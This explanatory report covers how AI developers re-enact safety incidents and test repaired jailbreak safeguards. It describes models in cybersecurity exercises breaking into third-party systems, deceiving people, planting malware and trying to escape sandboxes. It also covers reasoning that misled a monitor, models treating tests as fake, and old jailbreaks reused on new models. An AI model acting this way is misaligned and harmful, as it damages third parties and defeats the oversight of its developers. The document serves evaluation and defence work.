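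The researchers then gave the simulator the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The judge now picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

A hacking incident is harder to simulate than a coding session. The test can't use a read-only connection to a third party's systems, because reading someone's private records can itself be the harm. The original transcript also helps less once the new model acts differently from the old one, because the simulator then has to make up much of what the model finds on the internet.

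### Running many continuations and defining the act

A single continuation can be misleading. The internal research model stopped by itself when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic restarted it from that point many times, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 0.43). But if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

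Before running the replays, the tester has to write down which actions count toward the rate. Opus 4.7 engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of replays. In 48% it only read public pages or user data, and in 21% it tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system. The rate is therefore about 69% or 21%, depending on the definition.

A model's explanations can also mislead the grader. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which kept describing the environment as simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. For the internal research model, the reasoning helped, because the monitor detected the harm only because the model had mentioned it. It makes sense to grade each run with and without the reasoning and have a person read the cases where the verdicts differ.

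### The rates by model

The models in the four incidents ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's released products, as is normal in such exercises. Re-enacting these incidents therefore measures how the model itself behaves, not whether a classifier would have stopped it. Anthropic checked the classifiers separately on the three incidents it studied in depth. Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked each one almost immediately because the instructions openly describe an attack, but they would also have blocked the legitimate exercise.

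Anthropic also built new scenarios that run from the beginning. An automated auditor, itself a language model, simulates an environment and tries to draw misconduct out of the model being tested. In the first scenario, a hacking exercise has no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic counted the runs in which the model did at least one severely harmful thing, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. In the second, the model can't finish an ordinary coding task without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it works in.

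| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic reports 150 runs for the hacking exercise. If that means 150 per model, the 95% confidence intervals are about 75% to 87% for Mythos 5, 24% to 39% for Opus 5 and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. Chance can't explain the gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models, but it could easily explain the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

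These intervals cover only the variation between runs of one scenario. Because the auditor tries to provoke misconduct, Anthropic thinks the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. Anthropic doesn't know how often real users create the same conditions.

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are clearly better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but they did worse than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the hacking exercise. This may be because the older models were less able to carry out some of the acts. Anthropic also writes that Mythos 5 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but Sonnet 4.6 is higher in Anthropic's chart.

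A third scenario imitates parts of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. Without that result, it would be unclear whether the eight models had behaved well or whether no model would attack in this scenario.

When Anthropic had newer models continue the original transcripts for one turn, the results varied widely between incidents. Opus 5 declined to proceed in every replay of the Mythos 5 transcript, about half of the replays of the Opus 4.7 transcript, and almost none of the replays of the internal research model's transcript. A test built from only one of these incidents would have given a misleading picture of Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in roughly 75% to 85% of replays of each transcript.

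### How the re-enactments changed the explanation

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* attributed the incidents to the misconfigured internet access. When Claude reached real systems, the company wrote, "it treated them as part of the exercise." By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now also blames two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

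Some of the evidence for bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result by itself. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, but the original model clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. This comparison exaggerates the bias because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original often didn't address whether the system was real. The original also had a reason to expect a simulation, since its instructions said it had no internet access.

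Editing the transcript gives stronger evidence. When Anthropic added signs at action 67 that the systems were real, the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. If the mistaken belief that the systems were simulated had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the behaviour. The model gave up its original route only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the model had reached the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

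The same method pointed to a different cause for Opus 4.7, which already treated the company as real but treated access to the system as permitted. Adding a record showing that the business had been registered for years made almost no difference. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted cut the rate of engagement from 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

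The lack of a way to end the task seems to have mattered for the internal research model. When Anthropic gave it a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, it used the command in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone. An exit command might therefore have prevented the internal model's incident, and clearer permissions might have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, while Mythos 5 probably needed different training. Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause, but it now thinks it was a mistake to leave out some training tasks that reward a model for accepting failure.

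### OpenAI's production evaluations

OpenAI replays ordinary conversations instead of incidents. It described "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues tested a more developed version of the method in 2026. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details, deleted the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. Graders then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool results. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, and OpenAI can later check that forecast against real traffic.

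OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. When the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no more accurate overall than assuming no change from the previous model.

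The largest forecasting error was for a behaviour in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one, not to changes in what users asked. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Such differences could also distort a re-enactment of an agent incident, where much more depends on the tools.

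In its main form, the method also regenerates only one reply, and OpenAI says it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The method would probably miss an incident like the Mythos 5 one, in which the model took dozens of actions before committing to its plan. The risk from such an incident is the frequency of the situation multiplied by the chance that the model acts badly in it. A re-enactment estimates only that chance, but production replays can help estimate the frequency if the situation is common enough.

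Outside testers can use public conversations. With 100,000 conversations from the WildChat collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

### Whether models recognise a re-enactment

A test can give the wrong answer if the model knows it is being tested. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Replaying real chats largely avoids the problem. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests. For conventional tests, the figure was 99% to 100%.

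Anthropic's rebuilt hacking exercise was much less convincing. In every run where a model did something severely harmful, it had treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of those runs for Mythos 5, the model believed the whole environment was simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The models were right that the situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to the real world.

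Recognising the test seems to have made the models behave worse, whereas the usual worry is that it makes a model behave better. The test is still useful, because Mythos 5 also called the real internet a simulation, and a model that considers harm acceptable in a fake system is dangerous whenever it mistakes a real system for a fake one. But the rates don't show what the models would do if they were convinced that the system was real.

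Telling the model that it is in real use doesn't work well. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models told this still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%. Better simulated tools should help more, but some genuine tasks look like tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. If a real request for the same task would make the model equally suspicious, the test still represents real use. If the suspicion comes from an implausible tool result, the tester should fix the simulator.

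Anthropic has made its three scenarios a standard part of testing before release. It would help to publish the number of runs in which each model treated the environment as real. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did nothing severely harmful in any of those runs. With 100 such runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severely harmful behavior would be about 3%, but with only five, it would be 45%.

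## Testing the fix and the speed of response

Once a tester has turned an incident into tasks, the developer can use them to check whether a change to the safeguards worked. The change is often a retrained classifier, and retraining can break something that worked before, so the tests have to cover more than the incident that prompted the fix. The developer also needs to know how quickly it can deliver a fix, because attackers can use the jailbreak until it does.

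### Four checks on a repaired safeguard

| What the tester runs | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| The original bypass, many times | The fix is too weak, or it hasn't reached every product |
| Variants kept out of training | The classifier has memorised the reported wording |
| Tasks from all older incidents | Retraining has undone an earlier fix, or the policy has changed |
| Ordinary harmless traffic | The classifier now blocks too much |

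The tester should replay the original bypass on every product that offers the model, including the website, the coding tool and the API. If the bypass still works on only one of them, the classifier is probably fine but missing from that product.

Unseen variants matter because attackers don't stop at the version the developer has blocked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes an automated system, built by the two government institutes, that started from a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal. A jailbreak that a fix has mostly stopped could be a starting point for the same process. Because the tester wrote the held-out variants before the new classifier existed, a person or an adaptive program should also spend some time attacking the repaired system.

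Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes an early test against older incidents. Anthropic collected successful attacks from a bounty on an early version of its classifiers and kept those that had extracted at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A later system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, blocked 93.1% of these attacks. The version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%, so it let through about a quarter as many.

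An average score across past incidents can hide one that has come back. Suppose a developer has 50 past incidents with the same number of tasks for each. If the new classifier blocks every task from 49 of them and half the tasks from the last, it scores 99%. The tester should therefore report each incident's score separately. Before calling a failure a regression, they should check that the current policy still prohibits the request.

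The check on ordinary traffic needs a random sample of real requests, because harmless requests that resemble harmful ones show where the classifier is most likely to go wrong, but not how often users will notice. The tester can run the old and new classifiers on the same recent traffic, without letting the new one block anything, and have people read the requests the two classify differently.

### What Anthropic published about Fable 5's fix

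Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 after the Amazon report shows how much of this a developer may leave out. When Anthropic restored the model on July 1, 2026, it said that its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker.

That covers the first check but leaves out the number of attempts, which matters when the success rate is this high. If the classifier had blocked 995 of 1,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 98.8% to 99.8%, so a true rate slightly below 99% would still be plausible.

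It also isn't clear what counts as a "case". Anthropic may have rerun Amazon's own prompts many times, or it may have applied the same rewording to many different pieces of code. The second would be a much harder test and would partly serve as the check on variants. Anthropic gave no separate results for variants or for older incidents.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already complained about excessive blocking when the model first came out. Each false positive disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would, because Opus 4.8 answers instead.

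The fallback also makes the fix's benefit harder to judge. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in Amazon's report too, so a user whose request the classifier blocks may still learn about the same flaws. If so, the fix added false positives to block something that did little harm. The fix would be much more useful if the technique also worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

There is little outside evidence about the fix. CAISI's favourable verdict is public only through Anthropic, and CAISI praised the old and new safeguards equally, so its verdict can't show that the fix improved anything.

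CAISI may not have been free to publish its own results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, so the absence of a CAISI report is not a sign that it found problems. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His statement confirms that officials were satisfied, but it gives outsiders no results to check.

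Anthropic has since promised to share new safeguards with the government after significant jailbreaks, so that officials can test them independently. Outsiders would benefit more if someone also published the number of attempts, the results on variants and the change in false positives, none of which would reveal how a jailbreak works.

### How a small rise in false positives adds up

In an invented example, a coding assistant receives 20 million harmless requests a day and 200 harmful ones that use a newly discovered jailbreak. The old classifier wrongly blocks 0.10% of the harmless requests and misses 20% of the harmful ones. The new classifier wrongly blocks 0.15% and misses 1%.

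| | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmful requests answered per day | 40 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one false block in a task with 200 exchanges | 18% | 26% |

A rise of 0.05 percentage points means 10,000 more false blocks every day. The new classifier also stops 38 more harmful requests, so it blocks about 263 additional harmless requests for each additional harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the harmful requests are for working exploits, but not if the answers are available elsewhere.

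The last row matters for programmers who let the model work through a long task alone, because one false block can interrupt the whole task or send part of it to a weaker model. The percentages assume that blocks occur independently, but in practice they probably cluster, so security engineers get many and most other people get none.

A rise this small is also hard to detect. In a test with 1,000 harmless requests, the old classifier would block an average of 1 and the new classifier 1.5. If each classifier were tested on a separate sample, the tester would need about 78,000 requests per sample for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Testing both classifiers on the same requests takes fewer, because only the requests on which they disagree affect the comparison.

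### Narrowing the biology classifier

Anthropic later had to solve the opposite problem in biology, where it had launched Fable 5 with almost every query blocked. Anthropic says holding the model back while it refined the classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked what it blocked. The August 7 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or explain symptoms, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so the model remained unsuitable for professional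 biology research.

The 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't by itself show whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive, since switching it off would have cut them by 100%. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figure for how often the old and new versions missed such requests. Its account of the rewritten rules suggests that the classifier became more accurate, at least in part.

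A developer that loosens a safeguard needs to run the same four checks. Old incidents matter even more in this case, because with a narrower safety margin, a jailbreak that once produced only harmless material may now produce something dangerous. The tester should rerun attacks that would once have counted as minor under Anthropic's scheme and grade the new answers from scratch.

Anthropic has continued to reduce blocking. Le Goff reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* that the company's first tests of Fable 5.2 showed about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1. Like the biology figure, this one doesn't measure how many harmful requests now get through. Some cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8.

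### How quickly a developer can respond

The time between the first use of a jailbreak and a working fix depends on how quickly the developer can notice the jailbreak, confirm it, and build, test and install a new classifier. Anthropic's ASL-3 report gives times for the last three steps. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, but installing it in the live product could take days.

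Faster training would hardly help, since training already takes less than an hour. The developer would save more time by installing the fix faster or noticing jailbreaks sooner. Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers in one to ten days, depending on how widely known and how powerful the jailbreak was, what the fix would cost and how it would affect legitimate users. An attack that exposed a basic weakness might need a new defence, which could take weeks or months.

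These times determine whether Anthropic can meet its prediction that a powerful public jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If each such jailbreak is fixed after three days, the prediction holds only if a new one appears at most once every 15 to 30 days. If a fix takes ten days, the limit is one every 50 to 100 days. These limits assume that no two jailbreaks are available at the same time.

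Anthropic also tested whether a quick fix would work. It split about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise in half by date, used the method from *Rapid Response* to generate variations on the first half, and trained a classifier on them. The attack success rate on the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Splitting by date is more realistic than splitting at random, because a developer can't train on future attacks. But both halves came from the same exercise, so the later prompts may include refinements of the earlier ones. The attackers in the second half were also trying to beat the old classifier. If they had faced the new one, they would have changed their methods when the old ones stopped working, and some would probably have succeeded. The result is good evidence that quick retraining stops attacks already in circulation, but weaker evidence about how well it handles new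 ones.

The fix had a drawback here as well. The classifier blocked 21.5% of a set of difficult but harmless biology questions, up from 17.9%, or about one more in every 28. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, so the increase doesn't represent all traffic, but it would matter to biologists. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce these mistaken blocks.

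A developer can measure the rest of the process with a drill. Clymer and colleagues recommend practising the response before release, so the developer knows it can fix a new weakness within the time it has allowed. In one drill, a tester could send a new jailbreak through the ordinary reporting form without warning the staff who handle reports, and record when they confirm it, when a fix is ready and when the fix reaches users. In a second drill, the tester could use the jailbreak without reporting it, to find out whether monitoring detects it.

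When a fix will take too long, the developer can put a cruder one in place first. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic rerouted some risky prompts to a weaker model until the new classifier was ready. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals are using to attack power grids or banks, Anthropic has said it will begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. A cruder fix will usually block too much, so the developer should set a date for replacing it.

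### The safety case's patching test

A drill shows how long a fix takes, but not how much the fix slows a determined attacker. Clymer and colleagues designed a test for that in their safety case. Their hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours, training them on jailbreaks that its output classifiers detected, bounty hunters submitted or people posted online.

An ordinary red-team exercise would make these daily patches look nearly useless, because a red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could put every request in the test through it in one afternoon, before the first patch arrived. A real novice with the same jailbreak can use only a few answers a day, because the rest of the day goes into other work on the weapon.

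Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch after 24 hours or after a red-teamer has obtained N harmful answers, whichever comes first. They set N, the largest number of answers a real attacker could use in a day, at three. If a red-teamer finds a jailbreak at 9:00 a.m. and has three answers by 9:30, the developer patches the system then, and the red-teamer has to get past the new version to continue. If every patch works, someone who needs 30 answers has to break the safeguards ten times.

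When safeguards are strong, red-teamers may find so few jailbreaks that the developer rarely gets to test a patch. Clymer and colleagues suggest running a separate test that deliberately over-represents successful jailbreaks. When one red-teamer finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variants and gives each to a different member of the team. Each variant serves as a separate "what if" scenario, so the estimate depends less on luck.

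In a hypothetical example, 200 red-teaming sessions produce two jailbreaks. Ten variants of each give the developer 20 trials of its patching process instead of two. The developer can use these trials to estimate how far an attacker gets after finding a jailbreak. It must multiply that estimate by the chance of finding one, 1% per session here, to estimate the overall risk. Because the 20 trials come from two original attacks, they are less informative than 20 separate discoveries.

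The limit of three answers is the weakest part of the method. An attacker who expects a patch within a day has good reason to ask for a month's worth of help at once and save the answers. They couldn't anticipate every follow-up question, since many would depend on how the work went, but they might get a complete plan. The developer can allow for this by setting N higher, which makes the test harder to pass.

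The test can also overestimate the developer's ability to detect jailbreaks. The developer knows when a red-teamer has obtained three answers because it grades them, but nobody grades a real attacker's answers. A jailbreak that the monitoring misses never enters the training data. To keep the test realistic, the developer should patch only the jailbreaks that its monitoring detected or that it could have learned about from a report.

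### Retraining detectors as attacks change

Even a fix that passes every check will become less effective as attackers change their methods. *JailbreaksOverTime* measured this by training a detector on the first month of its dated prompts from 2023 and testing it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks the detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained the detector every week. Each version labelled that week's new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and they trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless queries, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the one that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels did no better.

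Self-training worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for each version of the detector to recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks. It also depended on having enough human labels at the start. When the researchers began with only one week of human labels and allowed 0.3% false alarms, weekly self-training caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, while retraining on human labels caught 99.8%. With monthly retraining, the self-trained detector caught 95.6%, almost exactly the same as one that was never retrained.

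Self-training fails on completely new kinds of attack, because a detector that labels a new attack as harmless will train on that mistake. The researchers tried two automated attack methods that weren't in the data, and the detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that had produced harmful answers.

The researchers built a second system, called active monitoring, to find such attacks. It starts from conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected technique from the request, and the system tries the technique with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm. If the model answers at least five of them, the system flags the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

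Active monitoring caught 51% of the successful attacks that used one of the new methods and 79% of those that used the other. On the 2023 jailbreaks, it was less accurate than the retrained detector, catching 95.9% of those that worked and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless queries. It also misses narrow jailbreaks by design, because they work for only one request. The researchers suggest using it to flag new attacks for human analysts, who can add them to the detector's training data. A developer could use the same method to look for unreported bypass incidents.

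The 99.7% figure probably won't hold for current systems. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 prompts on one website, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests and sampled according to popularity. The detector therefore saw many of the same prompts week after week. The study also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Attackers who knew about it could try to poison a self-training system, a risk that Sangfor's human checks are partly meant to reduce.

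The fixed detector's decline is more relevant to current practice because it shows how quickly a test result can become outdated. A developer can measure the same decline in its own product by running last quarter's classifier on this quarter's confirmed jailbreaks.

### Keeping old jailbreaks as permanent tests

Old attacks can also succeed against new models. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to *Security Stress Test*, the model refused every harmful request the testers made directly, on subjects including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The testers then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and it worked every time without any changes.

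Using the old jailbreak took about 15 minutes. FAR.AI developed two other attacks in about 45 and 150 minutes, and each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so bypassing the safeguards didn't ruin its answers.

FAR.AI concludes that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards failed to address a publicly known weakness. It isn't known whether DeepSeek tested the old jailbreak and released the model anyway. But a developer that keeps past jailbreaks and reruns them on each new model would have found the problem before release with a single public prompt.

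A permanent set of regression tests checks that old faults haven't returned. The developer adds tasks from each confirmed incident and reruns the whole set whenever it changes the model, a classifier or the blocking threshold. Most of the tasks will pass year after year, but they are worth keeping because they cost little to run and a failure shows which earlier fix has stopped working.

An old fault is especially likely to return in a new model, because the resistance that the developer trained into the previous model may not carry over. A separate classifier can stay in place when the model changes, so its fixes are more likely to survive. But a probe that reads the model's internal activations needs retraining for each new model.

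Regression tests matter most for models with downloadable weights. When a model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can respond to a jailbreak by updating the safeguards for everyone at once. DeepSeek can add a classifier to its own online service, where FAR.AI ran its tests, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. A jailbreak that works on those copies will keep working for as long as anyone uses them. Rapid response can't fix this, so the developer has to find the old faults before it releases the weights.

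## Comparing scores after the test set has changed

Each confirmed incident adds tasks to the developer's tests. If the test set has changed since last year, the difference between last year's score and the latest one reflects both how much the safeguards improved and how much the tests' difficulty changed.

*Dynabench* (2021) describes a research platform where people write examples that fool a language model, researchers retrain the model on them, and a new round begins. Over four rounds on hate speech, the examples got harder, but the newest models did best on every round. Scoring each model only on its own round would have hidden much of the improvement. Tasks built from incidents usually exaggerate the improvement instead, because the tester picks them from the old version's failures.

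### Why the old version starts at zero

A deterministic classifier gives the same verdict every time it sees the same input. If the tester keeps only inputs that got past the classifier, the classifier will always score zero on them, and any successor that blocks even one will look better.

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 variants of a reported jailbreak. The old and new classifiers each block 900 of them, but their mistakes are unrelated.

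| | New classifier blocks | New classifier misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier blocks | 810 | 90 |
| Old classifier misses | 90 | 10 |

If the test set contains only the 100 variants in the bottom row, the score rises from 0% to 90%, even though the two classifiers are equally good. The set also leaves out the 90 variants that only the new classifier misses, which the developer most needs to know about.

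Updates to AI models often make some things better and others worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on hard mathematics problems rose by 7.3 percentage points, but the newer model was reliably worse on 6% of the problems. The questions had nothing to do with safety, but a retrained safeguard could easily show the same pattern, and a test set built from the old version's failures can't reveal what the new version does worse.

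### When a repeat run looks like an improvement

Safeguards whose results vary from run to run cause a second problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system has a 99% chance of blocking each of 900 harmful inputs and a 50% chance of blocking each of another 100. The tester runs each input once, keeps those that get through, and runs them again on the same system.

| | Inputs | Expected to pass the first run | Of those, expected to be blocked on the second run |
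|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked 99% of the time | 900 | 9 | 8.9 |
| Blocked half the time | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 59 | 33.9 |

The system blocks none of the 59 inputs on the first run and about 57% of them on the second, although nobody has changed anything. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the inputs got through the first run only by luck, so the system is likely to block many of them on the second.

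Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, found a similar effect in a benchmark that tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions an agent can load. They tried a rule that uses an agent's score without a skill to decide whether to load it. On past results, the rule seemed to add 2 to 3 points. They then shuffled the labels showing which runs had used a skill, which removed any real effect of skills, and the rule still seemed to add 4 to 7 points. They had used the same runs to make the rule's decisions and to score it, so random variation in those runs inflated its score. On separate runs, the rule produced no statistically significant gain.

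Running the baseline several times before selecting inputs reduces the false improvement. If the tester runs every input five times and keeps those that get through at least three times, almost none of the 900 reliably blocked inputs will stay in the set, but about 50 of the other 100 will. The system will have blocked those 50 in about 31% of the selection runs and will block them in 50% of new runs, so the false improvement shrinks from 57 points to 19.

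To remove the rest, the tester should discard the selection runs and rerun the old system on the finished set. In the first version of the example, the old system's baseline would then be 57%, so a new system that blocks 80% has improved by 23 points, not 80.

Even then, the set consists of the old system's weak spots. To compare the two systems on the attack as a whole, the tester should write new variants, keep them whether or not they get through, and run both systems on all of them. In the earlier example with 1,000 variants, this would correctly show a tie at 90%.

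Choosing the best of several fixes causes the same kind of error. Suppose a developer tests five classifiers on 100 tasks, and each has a 90% chance of blocking any given task. If their errors are independent, the best of the five will score about 93% on average, and the developer will probably report that score. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this in systems where a language model proposes several rewrites and keeps the one that scores best. The winners' scores on the questions used to choose them were too high by about as much as a statistical model of noise predicted.

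Sangfor's update process has a mild form of this problem. As Ming and colleagues describe it, a new version can go live only if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on each older threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. Otherwise, it gets more training or starts again with new data. Two versions first scored 92.65 and 93.46 and passed after extra training. The published scores seem to come from the same test sets used for these decisions, so they may be slightly too high. Luck can't have raised scores much on the larger sets, which have nearly 2,000 items, but it could matter on the set of dangerous safety advice, which has 184.

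### Why the set is unfair to the classifier it came from

The same selection affects comparisons between companies. Suppose the two classifiers with 900 blocks each belonged to rival companies. On a test set made from one company's failures, that company's classifier would score 0% and its rival's 90%, and a set made from the rival's failures would reverse the scores.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this problem before jailbreaks were a concern. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they used 18 language models in turn to filter the easy examples out of four test sets. On one test, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model filtered the set. The ranking also depended on which model did the filtering. A model usually fell several places on a set it had filtered, and none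 rose.

The filter also kept a disproportionate number of examples whose correct label people disagreed about. Incident-derived tasks probably have the same weakness, since a classifier is most likely to misjudge requests near the edge of the policy. Some of the apparent failures may be disputes over the label. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a set's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

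Sangfor's results may include a recent example. The table compares the F1 scores of its original classifier with those of Qwen3Guard-8B, a safety classifier from Alibaba.

| Test | Sangfor's original classifier | Qwen3Guard-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six public safety benchmarks | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Classical Chinese attacks and harmless prompts, mostly from Sangfor's traffic | 72.7 | 93.4 |
| Classical Chinese attacks reproduced from a published method | 74.8 | 61.1 |

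Sangfor's classifier and Qwen3Guard-8B score almost the same on the public benchmarks. Sangfor's is far behind on the set built around a threat that had got past it, but ahead on attacks of the same type from an independent source. Choosing a threat because it got past Sangfor's classifier would produce this pattern, although the two sets also differ in other ways, and the independent one has no harmless items. Qwen3Guard-8B led on both kinds of set for role-play and mathematical notation, so selection can't explain every gap.

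A fairer method is to choose the tasks using models that aren't part of the comparison. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generated attacks with four small open models, selected the most effective prompts, and sent the same prompts to other models. Anyone can rerun the process with newer attacks when the set becomes outdated.

They also found that the hardest set isn't the best one for ranking models. In their main test of ten models, randomly chosen prompts had an average attack success rate of 53.1% and clearly separated 39 of the 45 pairs of models. Choosing the prompts that worked on the most development models raised the success rate to 81.8% but clearly separated only 32 pairs. Choosing the best prompts separately for each harmful request gave a success rate of 73.3% and separated 38 pairs.

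### Leakage into training

A developer can keep its test tasks private and still train on something too similar. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe five routes by which information about a test can inflate a score, and a private test set closes only the first. Four of them matter most for jailbreak tests:

- The task itself gets into the training data, perhaps reworded or translated.
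- The task is private, but its source is public, such as a social media post containing the original jailbreak.
- The task is new but follows a pattern that is common in the training data.
- A model with tools finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web.

The third is the hardest to avoid with tasks derived from real incidents, because the developer often uses one generator to write both the training and the test variants. A fix is meant to train the model on the pattern, so this is a fault only if the developer presents the score as evidence about other jailbreak techniques.

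Angulo and colleagues suggest a check for the third route. Before scoring, the tester chooses changes that shouldn't affect the correct verdict, such as new names or irrelevant extra sentences, and reports the scores on both the original and altered tasks. A drop larger than chance would explain suggests that the system has learned the pattern. They also provide a form for disclosing which routes a tester has closed, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. None of the 41 documents in their audit addressed all five routes, although the people coding the documents often disagreed.

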